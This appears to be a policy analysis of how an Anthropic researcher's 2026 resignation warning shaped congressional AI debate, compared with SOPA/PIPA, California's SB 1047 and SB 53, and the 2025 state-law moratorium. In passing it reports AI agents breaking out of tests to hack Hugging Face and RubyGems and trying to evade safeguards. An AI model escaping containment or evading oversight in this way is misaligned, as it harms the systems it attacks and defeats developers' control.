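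The reported audience figures differ mainly because the count kept rising. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote for the Associated Press on 9 September that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported more than 110 million views the same day, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported more than 170 million the following week, which is the best figure for the total. The Associated Press probably also meant views, which X counts each time it displays a post, so one user can account for several.

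The thread also reached Congress through the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) included a note that members of Congress in particular needed to know what AI's creators feared, although the warnings were "impossible to validate". PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) covered the thread on 9 September with a reporter from *The Wall Street Journal*, and CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon. The podcaster Joe Rogan interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own resignation had helped to expose OpenAI's exit agreements two years earlier. Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread. It is unclear whether most other members saw it on X or heard about it from a newsletter, a television programme or a colleague.

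### What members of Congress called for

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported on 11 September that dozens of members had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. In The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, Reuters judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because it included legislators who seldom take a forceful part in debates about AI. These were some of the responses:

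| Member | Party | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Anna Paulina Luna (Florida) | Republican | Called for a special session of Congress on AI |
| Rep. Nathaniel Moran (Texas) | Republican | Asked for "prudent" policymaking that would still let AI flourish |
| Sen. Ted Cruz (Texas) | Republican | Said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar |
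| Sen. Josh Hawley (Missouri) | Republican | Sent OpenAI 16 questions about a hack by one of its AI agents |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Connecticut) | Democrat | Asked OpenAI about reports that its agents had tried to evade safeguards |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders (Vermont) and Rep. Greg Casar (Texas) | Independent and Democrat | Promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| Rep. Ted Lieu (California) | Democrat | Pressed for his bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems |
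| Sen. Ruben Gallego (Arizona) | Democrat | Proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI |
| Sen. Mark Kelly (Arizona) | Democrat | Wrote that Washington "needs to wake up" |
| Reps. Josh Gottheimer (New Jersey) and Mike Lawler (New York) | Democrat and Republican | Announced a bill for federal guidelines on controlling AI agents |

Some of these members would probably have acted without Coxon. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hawley asked about that incident, and Gottheimer and Lawler cited it as the reason for their bill. Several members had sent OpenAI similar letters in the weeks before Hawley's. Sanders and Casar had announced their ban on 3 September, and Lieu and Moran had introduced the kill-switch bill in July. For them, the thread was new evidence for something they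 already wanted. There is a stronger case that it influenced members like Luna, and those who don't usually speak up about AI.

A member could also call for action without believing Coxon. The ranking Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee on AI, because it would save the lawmaker's own staff from having to learn the subject. Support for a select committee is therefore not reliable evidence that the thread had alarmed a member.

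The leaders who decide what Congress votes on hardly changed their plans. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of a wider effort. The House was in recess when the thread appeared and had only one week of work left before the elections of 3 November, so many Democrats talked about 2027 instead. Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be one of the top priorities of the next Congress. The lack of a law by election day is poor evidence that the thread failed, because hardly any contested bill could have passed in the time left.

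### Bills and incidents that came first

Most of the proposals that members put forward that week had started earlier, some of them months or years earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Thune and Klobuchar introduce an earlier AI bill in the Senate |
| Early June 2026 | President Donald Trump signs an order suggesting that AI companies give the government 30 days to review new models before release |
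| 4 June | Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a bipartisan 269-page draft of AI legislation |
| From July | OpenAI and Anthropic announce, about a week apart, that their models broke out of tests and got into real computer systems |
| 23 July | Members introduce the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in the House |
| Late July | Thune tells Reuters that he has been working on AI legislation "for quite a while" |
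| 4 August | The White House discusses rules for advanced models with the leading companies |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their plan for a ban |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | California's governor signs a law on AI auditors |

The companies were also lobbying well before the thread. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes Sam Altman touring Capitol Hill in June to promote OpenAI's plan for federal oversight, which included mandatory reviews of models. He met Johnson, Sanders and the Democratic leaders of both chambers.

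The Frontier Act was the most developed of the proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces it to the June draft, which was so broad that as many as eight committees would have had to consider it. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split the draft into 11 bills, one of them devoted to the safety rules. Developers of the most advanced models would have to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". For three years, the bill would also override state laws on how companies build AI models, and it lost the support of some safety advocates and Democrats as a result. The bill was introduced on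 23 July, although *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives June, the month of the draft.

Accounts of the Senate talks conflict on whether Coxon's resignation prompted the bill by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that the resignation had largely motivated it. Thune was already discussing the bill in July, so the September resignation cannot have been its origin. The resignation may have given the senators a reason to hurry, but anyone involved in the talks also had an interest in tying the bill to the biggest story of the week.

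California's legislature passed the country's first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products before Coxon's thread appeared. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law the day after the thread, which could at most have influenced his decision to sign. LaCasse describes two new laws. One tells a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new advanced models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029.

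### Earlier warnings and competing causes

Congress had already heard a message like Coxon's. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions about advanced AI. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril" from AI and other risks. Understanding AI compared the three and found that only Coxon's message "broke through". Saunders drew less of a reaction than Coxon's thread on X, even though he spoke to legislators in person.

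Much had changed by September. Americans had spent the summer reading about agents that escaped from tests, and many were angry about data centres near their homes. Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at the company, had endorsed Coxon. Days earlier, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening phase. An election was two months away. Three resignations are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

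OpenAI was also pressing Congress then. On 9 September it announced that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements and, according to LaCasse, emailed a number of congressional offices urging them to "act now". A member who called for legislation the next day might have read the thread, the email or both. Coxon may have prompted the email, which would make it part of his influence, but OpenAI had reasons of its own after the Hugging Face hack.

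On 10 September *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic had halted work by several scientists that could have led to biological weapons. On the 11th *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the 12th calling for slower development of AI, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. AI-related shares fell around the world on the 14th. Officials' actions after Amodei's essay are much harder to attribute to Coxon's thread unless it prompted the essay, and there is no evidence whether it did.

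Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, saw the attention itself as the problem, calling the result "mass panic" and a bad setting for making policy. They argued that officials could use existing laws, and that the AI companies' sudden interest in slowing down might have more to do with their heavy spending than with safety. If they are right, the thread helped the companies present a financial need as a public duty. But this explanation fits the chief executives better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his equity.

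The thread probably did make Congress's reaction faster and wider. Sanders and Casar cited the warnings within a day, and Reuters noticed unfamiliar voices among those who joined them. Reuters's observation is the only comparison available, because nobody seems to have published a count of members' posts about AI for the weeks around 8 September. Researchers could easily make one by counting how many members posted about AI in the week after the Hugging Face disclosure and in the week after the thread, and recording which event each member mentioned.

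### The Senate talks and the president

Optimism about a bipartisan AI safety bill lasted about a day. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce one as early as the following week. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) then reported that senators still disagreed about how far the bill should go.

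Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes the draft under negotiation, which would have given developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

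Cruz, who had read the thread to the end, wrote on X that the bill would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Coxon had warned mainly about a different danger, systems that improve themselves until nobody can control them.

On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had great power over the companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Johnson said the next day that the companies could "self-police" and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry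 to work out its own rules first. Several senators said that their party's policy lunch that day had not discussed AI regulation in any depth.

The attention may even have made a bill harder to pass. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been negotiating with little publicity, and in June Trump had signed the order suggesting government reviews of new models. After 14 September, a Republican who backed the bill would have been contradicting the president on a subject in the news every day. This explanation is a guess about motives, and the senators already disagreed about overriding state laws and how strong the rules should be.

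Two senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, and Republican objections blocked both. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, brought up a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was so open-ended that it might cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause delay. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) describes the other blocked bill, an AI safety measure by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

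Requests of this kind are weak evidence of how close a bill is to becoming law. A senator can make one without a hearing, a committee vote or any sign of wider support, and an objection still produces news coverage. Kennedy had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that he wasn't sure whether anyone would object, and that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections.

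By 29 September the main talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Klobuchar said that no committee would act before the election, and Cruz said he was frustrated. Wolfe's research on how bills become law had found that press coverage could change how quickly a bill moved, if not whether it passed. After three weeks of intense coverage, the senators had still not introduced the bill that Gold had expected within days.

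### The White House accord

The same day, Trump and six company leaders signed a one-page accord at the White House. Besides Amodei and Musk, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the four steps that each company agreed to take:

1. Monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
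2. Set up an internal team to make sure these controls work.
3. Have an independent external auditor assess them.
4. Give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving the reports and making sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. On the day he signed, Trump said he would never stifle AI's growth.

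The accord is the official action that autumn most likely to have been influenced by the September alarm. Johnson had announced the meeting on 15 September, a week after the thread, at a press conference where he also called the industry's warnings overstated. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting's purpose as addressing Americans' fears about AI. But those fears included the cost of electricity and the spread of data centres, which the executives also promised to act on. The White House had also already started work on voluntary rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a meeting in early August with many of the same companies, after which the administration kept the details private. More than two dozen AI safety advocates, from both left and right, asked the administration to publish them.

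The September accord is public, so outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor or set up a board committee, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. The accord says it may at some point "make sense to codify these steps into laws". Supporters of the Frontier Act can quote that sentence, since their bill would also require independent audits.

### The midterm elections and the next Congress

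Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring, apparently citing the same poll, report that 56% of voters called the two a "crucial or major factor".

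The question combined AI and data centres, so the result cannot show how many voters were thinking about the dangers Coxon described. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that concerns about land and electricity accounted for a good part of the 56%. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, had built his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Understanding AI pointed out in September that Americans were already critical of data centre construction before extinction became a national subject.

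Members of Congress have other ways of learning that voters care about AI. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who with Lieu leads the push for a select committee, said AI was consistently one of the top issues when he talked to voters at home. If many of his colleagues were hearing the same thing, they would have had reason to take up AI before November even if Coxon had resigned quietly.

It remains uncertain whether the select committee will be created. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled it out by October, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not taken a position. House members have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal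 bipartisan group of more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Moran is one of its three leaders.

Congress has made more progress on the costs of AI than on its possible effects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. For the rest of the month, members who discussed AI companies focused largely on a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and the company's sales to China, and House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill.

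Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. In a change close to Coxon's main point, it would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards exist. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban later in September. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research.

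In Kingdon's terms, this would be an effect on the alternatives as well as the agenda, and a more lasting one than a week of posts by senators. But OpenAI's appeal to Congress on 9 September was also about self-improvement, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote about the same subject when he joined OpenAI's board that day. Trahan's drafts and her staff's emails might show whose argument persuaded her, but they are not public.

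Democrats could not enact any of these bills alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the party will hold, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

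## Online campaigns over particular bills

The Senate's main AI bill stalled within weeks of Coxon's thread, but people in technology who organise online to stop a bill have a better record. In January 2012, websites and their users protested against two copyright bills, and Congress shelved both two days later. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that investors, founders and researchers had argued over on X. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The opponents won all three times, but good evidence that online campaigning was the main reason exists only for 2012.

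### The copyright bills of 2012

Two bills, the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), would have given prosecutors and copyright holders new ways to act against websites accused of piracy. Hollywood, the record companies, the US Chamber of Commerce and members of both parties backed them. Critics said the bills would lead to censorship and damage the internet's address system.

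In *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (2013), Benkler, Roberts and colleagues traced the debate over SOPA and PIPA from September 2010, when senators introduced an earlier version, to the end of January 2012. They searched a collection of blogs and news sites for the bills' names, then used software to follow the links on each relevant page until it found nothing new, which gave them 9,757 stories. For each week or month they mapped the sites involved, sizing each site by the number of links it had received from the others. They also sorted the sites by type, read many of the stories and talked informally to some of the organisers.

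A link shows that one participant thought another worth citing, but not how many people read either. The study also leaves out Twitter, Facebook, email and private meetings, so its findings apply more to websites than to social media. Reddit still ranked third by number of links from other sites, behind the technology blog Techdirt and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Techdirt received 337 links, while *The New York Times* received 78.

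For more than a year, few people outside this circle took part. Specialists' arguments spread when larger sites repeated them. In 2010, 87 internet engineers wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee about the internet's address system, and the EFF published their letter. In a January 2012 post on the blog of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Julian Sanchez rebutted the claim that piracy cost the United States $58 billion a year. Few sites linked directly to his post, but Techdirt did, and Reddit users shared Techdirt's article.

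His correction did not reach every legislator involved. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera*, a record of what members of Congress said about the bills, includes a 20 January statement in which a Georgia senator withdrew as a co-sponsor of PIPA but repeated the $58 billion figure as fact. He was evidently aware of the opposition to the bill but had not taken in one of its best arguments.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, gave the campaign time to grow. He placed a hold on the first bill in November 2010 and on PIPA in May 2011, signaling that he would object to any quick vote. Without the holds, the Senate might have passed a version of the legislation before most internet users had heard of it.

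Companies gave way to the campaign against SOPA before Congress did. On 21 December 2011, the House Judiciary Committee published a list of the bill's corporate supporters to show that it had business support. The next day, a Reddit user announced that he was moving 51 web addresses away from Go Daddy, a registrar on the list, and suggested that others do the same. Go Daddy dropped its support on 23 December.

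On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other sites blacked out their pages. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia blackout affirms overwhelming support for free and open Internet* (2012) counted 162 million people who saw Wikipedia's protest page and more than 8 million American readers who used it to look up their representatives. The Los Angeles Times' *Wikipedia* (2012) reports 4.5 million signatures on Google's petition and 2.4 million tweets in 16 hours. Nobody knows how many of the 8 million called. Benkler and colleagues write that several million people phoned or emailed Congress that day, and Techdirt's *8 Million People Looked Up Their Elected Officials' Contact Info* (2012) reports Senate staff saying their phones rang non-stop, though Techdirt was part of the campaign. The look-up tool was probably the most important part of the page because it led readers to call,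 and congressional offices count calls more carefully than tweets.

ProPublica counted the positions of members of Congress before and after the protest:

| Position on SOPA or PIPA | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning against | 0 | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

Benkler and colleagues overstate the change by calling it a "major flip". The number of supporters fell by 15, while the number of members with no known position fell by 97, so most of the new opponents had not publicly changed sides, and some may have disliked the bills already. Part of the change is also better record-keeping, because ProPublica relied on readers to send in statements and created the "leaning" category only that Wednesday. Still, at least six co-sponsors withdrew that day, when only two had done so before, and ProPublica found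 nobody who came out in favour.

The bills were already in trouble. WBUR (2012), a Boston radio station, reported that the White House had announced its opposition the weekend before. But the White House was responding to online petitions, one with more than 50,000 signatures. Nothing else that happened on the 18th would explain so many statements in one day.

Members also said what had influenced them, often on the protesting sites. Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, withdrew on Facebook as a co-sponsor of PIPA, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *SOPA blackout* (2012) he said he had heard "legitimate concerns" about it. A Texas representative took his name off SOPA "based on all the input so many of you have provided". A Minnesota senator who had backed PIPA complained of misinformation, but he accepted a delay and listed the emails, Facebook messages, tweets and phone calls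 he had received.

On 20 January, the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, postponed the vote on PIPA planned for the following Tuesday, and the House committee shelved SOPA. Patrick Leahy, PIPA's author, called it a "knee-jerk reaction". ProPublica's count from the previous evening, reported by the technology news site Neowin, still had more senators in favour of PIPA (37) than against it (22). But supporters needed 60 votes to end debate, so 41 opponents could block the bill, and Reid could see that opposition was growing.

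Some people attributed the defeat to ordinary lobbying, arguing that Google and Facebook had become as strong as Hollywood. Benkler and colleagues think the public campaign mattered more, but their maps could hardly show lobbying, because it leaves few links. Statements by members of Congress support their view better than the maps do. Benkler and colleagues also warn against expecting a repeat, because the subject was technology, which appealed to the people best able to organise online, and because Congress offers many places to block a bill.

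### SB 1047 in California

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, SB 1047 began when an acquaintance of the blog's author explained the risks of AI to a state senator. She heard months later that he had taken what she said seriously. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down.

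LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* describes investors and developers criticizing the bill on social media to stir up opposition and persuade Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) checked several of the opponents' claims against the bill's text, but did not check supporters' claims. Some of the opponents' claims were wrong. Y Combinator, for example, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but the jail risk was for perjury, which in California requires knowingly making a false statement.

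Wiener changed the bill in August anyway, and several of the changes match the complaints:

| Complaint | Earlier text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have to prove that a model could never cause a catastrophe | "Reasonable assurance", defined as less than full certainty | "Reasonable care" |
| Developers could go to jail for mistakes | Safety plans submitted under penalty of perjury | Civil liability for lying |
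| The shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, which anyone can download and alter | Unclear whether it covered copies outside the developer's control | Only models the developer controls |
| A new state agency would lack the expertise to regulate AI | Frontier Model Division | A smaller Board of Frontier Models |
| The state could punish a company before any harm | The attorney general could sue over negligent safety practices | Lawsuits only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent |

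Brookings thinks the widespread false claims about proof probably helped get "reasonable assurance" removed from the bill. If so, Wiener may have found it easier to drop the phrase than to keep explaining it. Removing the perjury penalty probably made little practical difference, since prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases.

The last change in the table weakened the bill the most and has the clearest source. Anthropic requested it in a letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on 23 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The company told her that opposition came largely from provisions outside the bill's "safety core". In a post on X reproduced by the news site Maginative, Wiener credited feedback from conversations with developers, startups and academics. Social-media posts about the bill may have helped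 by making legislators want a compromise, which Anthropic's letter supplied.

The votes give a rough idea of how far legislators moved. According to Bustamante's summary of the bill's history in a legal newsletter, the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May and passed the amended version 30 to 9 in August. Opposition grew even though the text had become milder. Supporters lost only two votes, so most of the new opponents must have been senators who had not voted the first time. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16.

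Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He also mentioned California's lead in AI and warned of "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public. He did not mention jail, startups or open source, which had been the focus of much of the online criticism. Amendments had already addressed some of those complaints, so their absence from the message is weak evidence that he never heard them.

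Newsom's point about high-risk settings is close to one of the critics' main arguments, the AI researcher Andrew Ng's complaint that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. After the veto, Ng (2024), in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, thanked the people he thought responsible. Martin Casado, an investor, had organised "significant community efforts", and Garry Tan had organised Y Combinator against the bill. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li and her institute had "connected with politicians". Even in this account from the winning side, public campaigning and private access worked together.

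Newsom had plenty of other reasons to say no:

- Eight Democratic members of the US House from California wrote asking him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi criticised it.
- The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 in six months on lobbying the state over this and dozens of other policies.
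- Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, which is hostile to the veto, points out that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist.

Twelve days before vetoing the AI bill, Newsom told a technology conference, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). An online *Open Letter* asking for the veto had also warned of a "chilling effect", but the phrase is too common to show that he took it from the letter.

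The bill had well-known supporters too, including Elon Musk and the actors' union. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said polls showed that the public backed it and that tech workers were even more likely to support it. If that is roughly right, the opponents on X did not represent even most people in their own industry.

### SB 53, a year later

Newsom signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Newsom had in the meantime convened a working group on the most advanced models to draw up a policy framework, and the new bill followed. It passed the state Senate 37 to 0. SB 53 relies mainly on transparency, and in his signing message Newsom (2025) stressed the state's ability to monitor and respond to "critical safety incidents".

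SB 53 also concentrates on the largest developers, so regulating by size was probably not Newsom's decisive objection to SB 1047 in 2024. The process and the burden on companies had changed. Newsom could point to his own experts, and the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that in September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes a year of negotiation. The online fight over SB 1047 may have taught both sides which provisions would cause trouble, but the evidence suggests that committees and letters, rather than a surge of posts, shaped SB 53.

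### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years with a moratorium in President Trump's budget bill. The House passed it. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee then rewrote it, and Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that their 5 June version tied it to $500 million in new broadband money. States that enforced their AI laws would have risked losing federal funds.

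The largest technology companies supported the AI provision that the Senate removed from the tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and says that two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it.

Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* lists tech workers and leaders among those alarmed by the moratorium, along with academics, advocacy groups and state officials. But no published study appears to have counted posts against the moratorium, and the senators who led the opposition gave reasons other than online posts.

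The state officials had more influence, and they had their own powers to defend. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. A Republican senator can ignore an angry engineer in another state far more easily than her own state's Republican governor, who answers to the same voters.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the pivotal senator. She argued that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) explains that it could have halted enforcement of Tennessee's laws on deepfakes and on AI in education. The Markup (2025) reports that Republican dissenters also raised concerns about jobs and states' rights.

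Over the last weekend in June, Blackburn agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the new version did nothing to protect children or consumers, according to the privacy association IAPP. By the end of Monday, 30 June, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment before dawn the next day.

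The 99 votes to remove the moratorium make the opposition to it look broader than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted for the amendment, four Republicans were enough to pass it. Once Blackburn and a few others had decided to vote for it, the moratorium's remaining supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it and could easily defend a vote against it at home. Some of them had been ready to accept a five-year moratorium the day before.

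The dispute continued after the defeat. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding depend on those laws, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Congress has still not overridden the state laws.

### Conditions that separate the three cases

| | SOPA and PIPA | SB 1047 | State-law moratorium |
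|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Drop the bills | Veto the bill | Delete one provision |
| Contact with officials | Calls and emails from constituents on a huge scale | Letters, lobbying and meetings | Pressure from state officials |
| Large companies | On both sides | Mostly against the bill | Leading ones for the moratorium |
| Decision | Senate vote due six days after the protest | Governor's deadline of 30 September | Vote on the budget bill |
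| Who could stop it | One senator for a while, then 41 | The governor | Four Republicans with the Democrats |
| Evidence that online campaigning changed the result | Strong | Mixed for the amendments, weak for the veto | Very weak |

In all three cases, the opponents had a simple demand, an imminent decision and a small number of people who could grant the demand. Because the cases share these conditions, the conditions cannot explain why the evidence for online influence is so much stronger in 2012. They may explain why stopping a bill is easier than passing one, although this is an inference from three cases. Supporters of the Senate's AI safety bill in 2026 needed 60 senators, the House and a willing president to agree on the same text, whereas in 2012 Wyden could delay a bill alone.

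The copyright bills differ most clearly from the other two in how much constituents contacted lawmakers directly. Wikipedia gave readers a name and a phone number when their senators were about to vote. SB 1047's critics produced threads, open letters and a lot of private lobbying, but there is no sign that millions of Californians called the governor. A similar number of calls might also sway Congress less now, since staff have learned that companies can buy or invent comments.

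Corporate allies seem helpful but not essential to online campaigns. Google brought the 2012 protest to people who had never read Techdirt, and most of the big companies that took a position on SB 1047 wanted it weakened or stopped. Yet in 2025 Microsoft and Meta lost to an alliance that had less money but the support of more governors.

The three cases are also a poor sample, because people remember campaigns that win. SB 1047's supporters campaigned online too, with a clear demand and the same deadline, and they lost. A fairer test would include bills that became law despite equally strong opposition from technical communities.
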